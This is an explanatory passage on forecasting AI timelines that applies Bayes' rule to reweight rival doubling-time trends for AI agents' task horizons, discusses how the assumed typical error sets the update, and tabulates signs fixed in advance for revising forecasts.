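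A spread of possible dates leaves planners without a single date to organise around. On Kokotajlo's figures, there is a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Governments therefore have to fund both emergency plans that they may never use and research that takes a decade. Ord warns officials against using the uncertainty to justify picking whichever date suits them or waiting until it is resolved.

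His case for broad distributions is persuasive for distant and loosely defined events. It does not justify equally wide forecasts for the next year, because experts who disagree about 2040 may expect almost the same time horizon next year. Broad forecasts also take a long time to test. Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo gave 27% for his somewhat different threshold. If neither threshold has been met by then, someone who started with equal weights on the two views would move only to about 55% on Ord's and 45% on Kokotajlo's. To find out sooner who is right, forecasters need to compare predictions of quantities they can measure every few months.

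### Reweighting rival models

Bayes' rule says how far to move. Each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that it gave to the result. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution on a scale of doublings, that probability is proportional to

exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²),

where *d* is the distance between forecast and result in doublings and *σ* is the typical error.

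Two forecasts for October 2026 extrapolated from GPT-5's 3-hour horizon in August 2025. One assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months and gave 12 hours, while the other assumed four months and gave 34. The actual horizon was about 40 hours, which is 1.74 doublings above the first forecast and 0.23 above the second. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, the relative likelihoods of this result under the two forecasts are 0.22 and 0.97. Forecasts that started with equal weights would now have weights of about 19% and 81%.

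The next forecast uses the new weights. Starting from 40 hours, the slow trend gives 131 hours after another year and the fast trend gives 320. Averaging the logarithms of these two figures gives about 205 hours with equal weights and about 270 with the new weights.

The answer depends heavily on *σ*, the typical error. The odds would be more than 300 to one with a typical error of half a doubling, but only about 1.5 to one with two doublings. Forecasters tend to understate their errors and so drop a model too quickly, so they should estimate *σ* from a back-test where possible. They should also avoid counting the same surprise twice. On the four AI outcomes of the 2022 tournament, multiplying the probabilities favours the experts over the superforecasters by 65 to one. If all four results had one common cause, the fair odds are closer to three to one.

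Bayes' rule can only divide weight among the models on the list, so a forecaster can add a third entry, "neither", with perhaps 10% of the weight and a very wide range of outcomes, in case both trends fail.

### Signs fixed in advance

People who interpret a result only after seeing it can nearly always fit it to the view they already hold. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand a few signs to watch for and how each should change their forecast.

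Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Wiblin would count it as a big change if the AI agents that now manage shops began to compete successfully with human managers. When he wrote, the bank balance of an AI-managed café in Stockholm had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and that of an AI-managed shop in San Francisco had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

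| Sign | Revision |
|---|---|
| 50% time horizon near 225 hours in July 2027 | Double the odds on a 3.6-month doubling time against seven months |
| 50% time horizon near 100 hours in July 2027 | Double the odds on seven months instead |
| AI agents finish software projects of several weeks alone | Cut the weight on late dates for automated AI research |
| A shop or café under AI management makes a steady profit | Bring forward dates for whole jobs, not just checkable tasks |
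| 80% horizon on AI companies' own tasks stays near 16 minutes for another year | Keep late dates for unsupervised work, whatever the clean tests show |

The first two revisions are small because nine months is too short to separate the trends. Starting from 40 hours in October 2026, the two trends reach 226 and 98 hours by July 2027, a gap of 1.2 doublings. With a typical error of one doubling, a result exactly on either trend line only doubles the odds in favour of that trend. Reaching odds of ten to one would take about 16 months, until early 2028. If METR could halve the error, eight months would be enough.
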